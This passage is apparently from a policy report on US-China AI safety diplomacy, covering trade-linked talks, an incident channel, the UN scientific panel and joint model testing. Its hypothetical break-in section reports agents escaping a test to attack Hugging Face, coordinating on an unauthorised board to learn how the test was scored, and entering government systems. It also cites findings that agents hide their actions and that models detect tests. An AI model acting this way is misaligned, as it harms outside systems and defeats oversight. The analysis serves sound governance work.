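The agendas differ more than the names. Before Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, Washington had also meant to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of AI agents in September, and to ask companies in both countries to share information about threats.

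China's public position is more general. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Holds Talks with US President Trump* (2026)). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, criticizes China for publishing no clear agenda and leaving the United States to shape much of the discussion. This could repeat the Geneva problem, since a delegation without its own agenda may fall back on its main complaint, which for China is chips.

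Trump's agenda is also uncertain. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and at the Shenzhen summit he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The eight features

| Feature | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personal capacity | No | Ministers and senior officials speak for their governments. |
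| Shelving clause | No | No published text sets the dispute over chips aside. |
| Narrow remit | Part | The subject is AI, but "risks and benefits" could cover almost anything. |
| Separate footing | No | Trade negotiators held the September session during a trade round. |
| Standing schedule | No | The leaders set one deadline and announced no secretariat. |
| Counted reciprocity | No | Neither side owes the other a fixed number of tests, visits or alerts. |
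| Shared product | Part | Prompt warnings would be useful to both, but the channel has no published rules. |
| Partial suspension | Part | A government could stop the meetings and keep the incident channel, if the two turn out to be separate. |

The AI dialogue most resembles the climate talks that China suspended in 2022, which also had a defined subject and almost nothing else to protect them. It has the personal attention of both presidents, as the climate talks did after Bali, but that protects it only while the two are on good terms.

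### Tariffs and AI at one table

The official dialogue most obviously lacks separation from the trade talks. When the White House announced a trade agreement in May 2025, it named He, Bessent and Greer as the officials who would continue the talks (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*). In July 2026, He used a video call with Bessent to raise China's concerns about new American trade curbs, Global Times reported. All three officials were in Manhattan for the AI session that September.

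The trade truce that these officials manage is temporary by design, and every renewal gives each side a chance to ask for something. In 2025 the governments suspended their steepest tariffs for 90 days, then for another 90, and then for a year. In September 2026 they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

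China would most like to ask for advanced chips. The United States restricts the sale of the best AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers. Greer said that these controls were excluded from the September talks. Stanciuc's report gives no reason for the exclusion, and nothing suggests that China agreed to it. Judging by the public evidence, the United States kept chips out of the talks by refusing to discuss them, and a president could quickly reverse that refusal.

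China had reasons not to press the point that week. Xi was about to arrive for a state visit that Beijing wanted to go well. China also seems less eager for the chips Washington will sell than American negotiators once assumed. The best chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese orders were few. Trump gave a similar account in May, saying first that chips had not come up in Beijing and then that China wanted to develop its own (Fudan University). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still attended both the May and September summits.

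The exclusion was also incomplete, because the trade truce already covered another export control. When the governments agreed to the one-year suspension in 2025, Washington promised to delay a rule that would extend its blacklist to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported. So He Lifeng could bargain over the blacklist as a trade issue, and then discuss AI safety with the same Americans.

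The arrangement came under pressure in November. On the 16th, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use American chips without importing any. Exporters now need a licence for chips that go to data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the summit. The Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to double if it lost access to computing power abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

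China did not cancel the summit, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention chips. In that sense the separation held, even though the summit also followed a scandal over Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Bessent said the scandal did not come up. But Xi was hosting twenty other economies in Shenzhen and had good reason to keep the meeting friendly. A Chinese government that wanted to respond to the rule could do so with less diplomatic damage by delaying the working-level AI session.

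The November rule also exposed a weakness on the American side, where the Treasury runs the dialogue but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Bessent had openly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played this down. He therefore cannot promise the Chinese a month without new chip restrictions before a session. Congress may make this harder, since in early December it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

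### A hypothetical lapse of the truce

In a hypothetical scenario, Trump and Xi leave Miami without extending the truce, after officials had tentatively scheduled the next AI session for a ninth round of trade consultations in late January. The terms of the truce are real.

1. On 10 January the suspended American tariffs take effect, and so does the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Some of those affiliates make AI models.
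2. China restores its controls on exports of rare earths and announces that conditions are not right for a ninth round. The announcement does not mention AI.
3. The AI session disappears along with the trade round. Nobody has cancelled it, so no official has to defend the decision. There is no other host to send out invitations, and no published date that anyone could be accused of missing.
4. After some weeks, factories short of magnets and importers facing higher prices push both governments back to the table. The first meeting is about tariffs and minerals, and AI waits for the one after.
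5. China now has something to sell. It can offer to resume the AI session in return for another delay to the affiliates rule, or for a softer version of the November chip rule.

This would probably be a delay of a few months. The negotiators met in Geneva about a month after tariffs peaked in April 2025, because trade negotiators need to talk during a trade war. The fifth step is more worrying because it would turn the AI talks into a bargaining chip, and both sides would remember that it had worked.

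If the AI session instead had its own host and a fixed date, China would have to withdraw from it specifically. It might still do so, as it did with the climate talks, but it would have to explain why a tariff dispute should stop engineers from comparing ways of testing models.

### A hypothetical break-in

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into real systems several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. A month earlier, during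 internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Neither case involved China. In a hypothetical case that does, an American company is testing how well its agents can hack, and a configuration error has left the practice network connected to the internet. At 6 p.m. on Saturday in California, which is 10 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing, the agents get into the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu and start copying passwords. Chinese engineers see a fast and skilful intrusion from American addresses. The company notices nine hours later, on Sunday evening in Beijing, when someone there is already drafting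 a recommendation on how to respond to an American cyberattack.

The incident channel exists for this situation, and officials would need answers to these questions before Saturday.

| What the channel must specify | The question in this case | What the governments have published |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Does an intrusion count if nobody has found any damage yet? | The incident must be "serious". Nobody has defined the word. |
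| Staff | Who in Washington makes the call, and who answers in Beijing on a Sunday night? | Nothing |
| Content | Does the warning include the agents' logs, or only the fact of the break-in? | Nothing |
| Response | Does Beijing hold off from retaliating, and for how long? | Nothing |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted as soon as the White House announced the channel that it had no threshold, and none has been published since. Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about an incident involving its own models. But anyone can download Chinese open models. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American bank, it isn't clear that Beijing would know about the attack, or that the model would still count as China's.

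The threshold for a warning is hard to set. If the governments set it low, they will have to report embarrassing accidents every week and will soon stop. If they set it high, the company in the example may spend the day when a warning matters most working out whether the intrusion is serious enough. A sensible rule might require a warning whenever an agent has entered the other country's systems and its developer cannot yet say what it did there. The company could tell within minutes whether that rule applied.

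Staffing may be the most neglected item. Asia Society notes that no American institution is clearly responsible for working with other countries to reduce AI risks, so the company might not know whom to call, and the official it reached might have no authority to call Beijing. A call can also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the balloon incident of February 2023.

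The Soviet Union and the United States wrote such rules down in a few short articles in their 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless, and both were to use the hotline set up in 1963 for urgent messages. Christopher LaRoche also draws on the Cold War contacts in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, and warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

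But AI incidents are easier to fake than nuclear accidents. A government that had hacked the hospital group on purpose could call and blame a runaway agent. The Chinese side would want to see the logs, and might learn from them how good American agents are at hacking. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to share a short list of evidence, such as the times, addresses and accounts affected, which would let the victim clean up without learning how the agents broke in.

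Some of the most dangerous incidents would probably never reach the channel. In the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help produce the report, and the chatbot had made the error. Aircraft were already in the air when someone caught it. CNN broke the story in September, and Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, cites it as a reason for cooperation on AI safety. The channel probably would not have applied, because no agent had escaped and no system had been hacked, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon volunteering the news. The military crisis agreement that the presidents promised in September, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up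 a new AI safety* (2026) mentions, would suit such cases better.

### Whether AI belongs in the trade talks

The best argument for keeping AI in the trade talks is that they have produced results faster than a separate AI dialogue did. The 2024 Geneva dialogue had its own delegations and agenda, and it met once. The trade negotiators took up the incident channel on a Sunday, and their presidents had approved it by the following Saturday. He Lifeng is a vice premier and Bessent is close to Trump, so neither has to struggle to get a proposal to his president. It also helps that Bessent, the treasury secretary, has taken on AI, since nobody else in Washington is clearly responsible for it.

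The second argument for holding AI sessions within the trade talks is that they are harder to abandon there than on their own, because both economies need the talks and neither government can walk away from them for long. This might help most in a crisis that has nothing to do with trade. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, for example, China still signed the audit agreement that kept its companies on the New York exchanges. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and if the next crisis is over Taiwan, the trade track may be the safest place for the AI dialogue.

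But if American negotiators can use tariffs to get China to discuss model testing, they have to expect China to use model testing to get chips. The obvious trade is safety cooperation for looser chip controls, which Sheehan would reject. Trade officials are also used to holding something back until the end of a negotiation, and a government that holds back a warning about a dangerous model does harm in the meantime. Nor are they the people who know how to test models. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive. Engineers could do this work just as well while their ministers were quarrelling.

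The arguments for the trade track are mostly about getting agreements approved, while those against it are mostly about what happens afterwards. They apply differently to the dialogue and the incident channel that the presidents agreed on in September. The dialogue can survive a missed session, and it benefits a good deal from having senior people in the room. The incident channel needs to keep working during a trade war, when each side is most ready to believe that a strange intrusion is deliberate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes. For the channel, this would mean duty officers calling each other every week, even when there is nothing to report and regardless of tariffs.

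## International AI safety reports and testing networks

The flu network, whose laboratories always have new viruses to discuss, survived the US withdrawal from WHO because each side still needed the other's viruses. American and Chinese scientists also serve together on international bodies that study AI, but none of them produces anything that either country would struggle to do without. The closest are a scientific report that the British government organises, a United Nations panel with a yearly conference, and a network of government institutes that test AI models.

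### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a shared summary of the research on advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the summary. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing.

Each government that attended the summit may nominate one person to an advisory panel, and so may the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel could comment on drafts, but Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on the text. Nominees who still disagreed could have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government could therefore block a finding, unlike under the Antarctic Treaty, where any voting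 member can block a decision.

China has taken part in both editions of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on the membership list as China's nominee. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and a researcher from Concordia AI helped write it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, but no Chinese AI developer did.

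The same July 2025 list included an American nominee, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. By February 2026, the United States was no longer among the nominating countries. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The government has not said whether it objected to the content or wanted fewer international commitments.

The United States lost only the right to comment on drafts when it left the report. Americans at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped write the second edition, American companies still reviewed it, and any official can download it. The report draws on published research, so a government can use it without contributing anything. Leaving the flu network is riskier because a country could lose access to virus samples.

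The report may still have changed how Chinese officials describe risk. It sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a private discussion in July 2026 said these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, this is better evidence of influence than most Track II dialogues can offer, though the speakers were anonymous and the summary does not identify the law.

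Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it. This protects the report from a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, but leaves it dependent on one government's willingness to fund it.

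### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country. Under the Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to write a yearly summary of existing research, without policy recommendations, and does not cover military AI. The panel has no budget of its own. The UN staffs it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may donate if the donations are public.

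When the UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while China urged it to concentrate on helping countries build their own capacity. Ukraine abstained because of concerns about a member Russia had nominated. According to the Inquirer, the American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

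The American vote did not remove any Americans from the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, along with two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. Members do not represent their governments, so a government has no seat to give up. It could still press its citizens to resign, which would be easier for Beijing than for Washington.

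The panel published a preliminary report in July. Its first single-subject brief, published on 21 September, covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that basic security practices had failed, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It also pointed to incident reporting in aviation and medicine as a model to adapt. A panel with American and Chinese members had assessed an American company's accident about two months after it happened, without needing any government's approval. But the Assembly gave the panel no power to demand a company's records, so it can only interpret what others have released.

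The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

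The Dialogue's future after New York is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that it has a mandate for only one more session, while the panel's members serve until 2029. In the session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly will consider whether to continue both. The United States has no veto there, so it could not end them alone, but both will need UN money, and the UN has promised them nothing extra.

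American officials object most strongly to bodies in which many countries share control. At a summit in New Delhi in February, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Later that week Trump and Xi announced their incident channel. China is more willing to work through the UN, but neither it nor the United States joined a group of 21 countries that called for stronger oversight of the most powerful models (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026)).

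### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name drops the word "safety", as the Trump administration had done earlier that year when it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

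The network's joint tests are the nearest thing AI has to the flu laboratories' shared work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions a pilot test in which members used software built by two of them, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a larger test of whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models that anyone can download. The prompts covered ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and five kinds of harm, among them violent crime, breaches of privacy and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

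The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the kind of harm. The AI judge also matched the human reviewers more closely in some cases than in others. Some prompts had to be adapted to local circumstances, since a literal translation of a question about fraud, for example, may describe a kind of fraud that doesn't occur in Kenya. An institute with only English speakers would have missed much of this. The testers therefore needed one another's help, at least a little, though they tested Mandarin without China's participation.

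Members could leave without much immediate loss. They would give up early knowledge of other institutes' methods and a say in designing the tests, but the network publishes results, and a rich country can hire translators. Members' duty to share is also weak, because the founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes commits them to sharing the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to share.

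| Body | Shared product | Standing schedule | Separate footing | Narrow remit | What a state loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Part: useful but public | Part: two full editions, about a year apart | Yes, while Britain pays | Yes, since the 2026 edition dropped subjects such as copyright and bias | Comments on drafts |
| UN scientific panel | Part: useful but public | Yes, until the Assembly reviews it | Yes | No, apart from excluding military AI | Almost nothing |
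| Global Dialogue | No | Part: one more session | Yes | No | A chance to influence the agenda |
| Network of institutes | Part: methods and joint tests | Part: regular meetings | Untested between rivals | Yes | Early access to methods and a say in test design |

The United States belongs to the network that runs tests, and China takes part in the bodies that write reports. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. According to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, 29 countries, none of them Western, have signed its founding agreement. If the United States and China develop testing methods only with their own partners, their results will become harder to compare.

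### A proposal to exchange tests

Chinese and American experts have both suggested working together on tests. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The unofficial digital economy group had already recommended making the two countries' results comparable. A routine exchange could work like this:

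1. Twice a year, an institute from each country agrees on one open model that both can download, so neither has to hand over a model of its own.
2. Each contributes 500 test questions, with translations and scoring rules.
3. Both put all 1,000 questions to the model, then exchange the answers and their scores.
4. They meet to work out why the scores differ.
5. Each uses what it has learned on its own country's closed models and keeps those results private.

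Suppose the American institute finds 120 harmful answers and the Chinese institute finds 300. They compare the answers and see that 150 of the extra 180 begin with a refusal but then supply part of what the user wanted. The American scoring software stopped at the refusal and marked them safe, so an American company using it would have been overrating its safeguards. Both institutes can read the answers, so neither needs to trust the other to find this out.

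The exchange would have a reason to continue because tests become less reliable over time. Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Each country can write new tests alone, but it cannot easily produce tests that its own developers have never seen, written by people who want to find faults. Such tests are useful, but losing them would harm a country less than going without a vaccine in winter.

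A test for biological weapons could teach people how to make them, and each side would also have its own fears. American officials would worry that techniques for drawing out a model's full ability would help a Chinese company build a stronger one. Chinese officials would worry that people would use their models' failures to argue for banning them abroad. Since the strongest American models would stay closed, China might also feel that it was again the only side being examined.

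These fears help explain why *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* rates joint evaluations as harder than work on shared protocols or verification (checking what others claim about their AI). The two institutes could therefore start with a protocol for running and reporting tests, then exchange test questions about ordinary crime, and leave weapons out.

### Who benefits

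The flu system addressed Indonesia's complaint by requiring companies to promise some of their vaccine to WHO. A similar complaint has come up in AI. In consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That September, Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Many governments would see little point in an exchange that only made American and Chinese models safer.

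Part of the flu bargain could apply to AI testing. A company that used the shared tests to support its safety claims could owe a measurable contribution in return, such as a set amount of free computing time for institutes in poorer countries. Those countries' governments could also ask for training and equipment in exchange for help with testing, since Swahili and Telugu speakers can judge answers that American and Chinese testers cannot.

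But WHO can attach conditions to a virus sample because a company has to sign for it. Anyone can copy an AI safety test, just as anyone can copy a virus's genetic sequence, which is already the weak point in the flu rules. The organisers could keep some questions secret and use them only in tests for members, but a company with a closed model would have to let outsiders use it or trust them not to leak the answers.

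The benefits also differ. A vaccine dose protects the person who receives it and threatens nobody, while access to a powerful model can help someone repair software or break into it. The US government has restricted Anthropic's newest models and would surely stop a company from promising a tenth of its capacity to a pool that included China.

The two rivals might find it easier to share software fixes. If a company's model found a flaw in software that both countries use, the company could send the fix to every member, protecting hospitals in both Chengdu and Chicago. A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so members would need to receive it at the same time and install it quickly.
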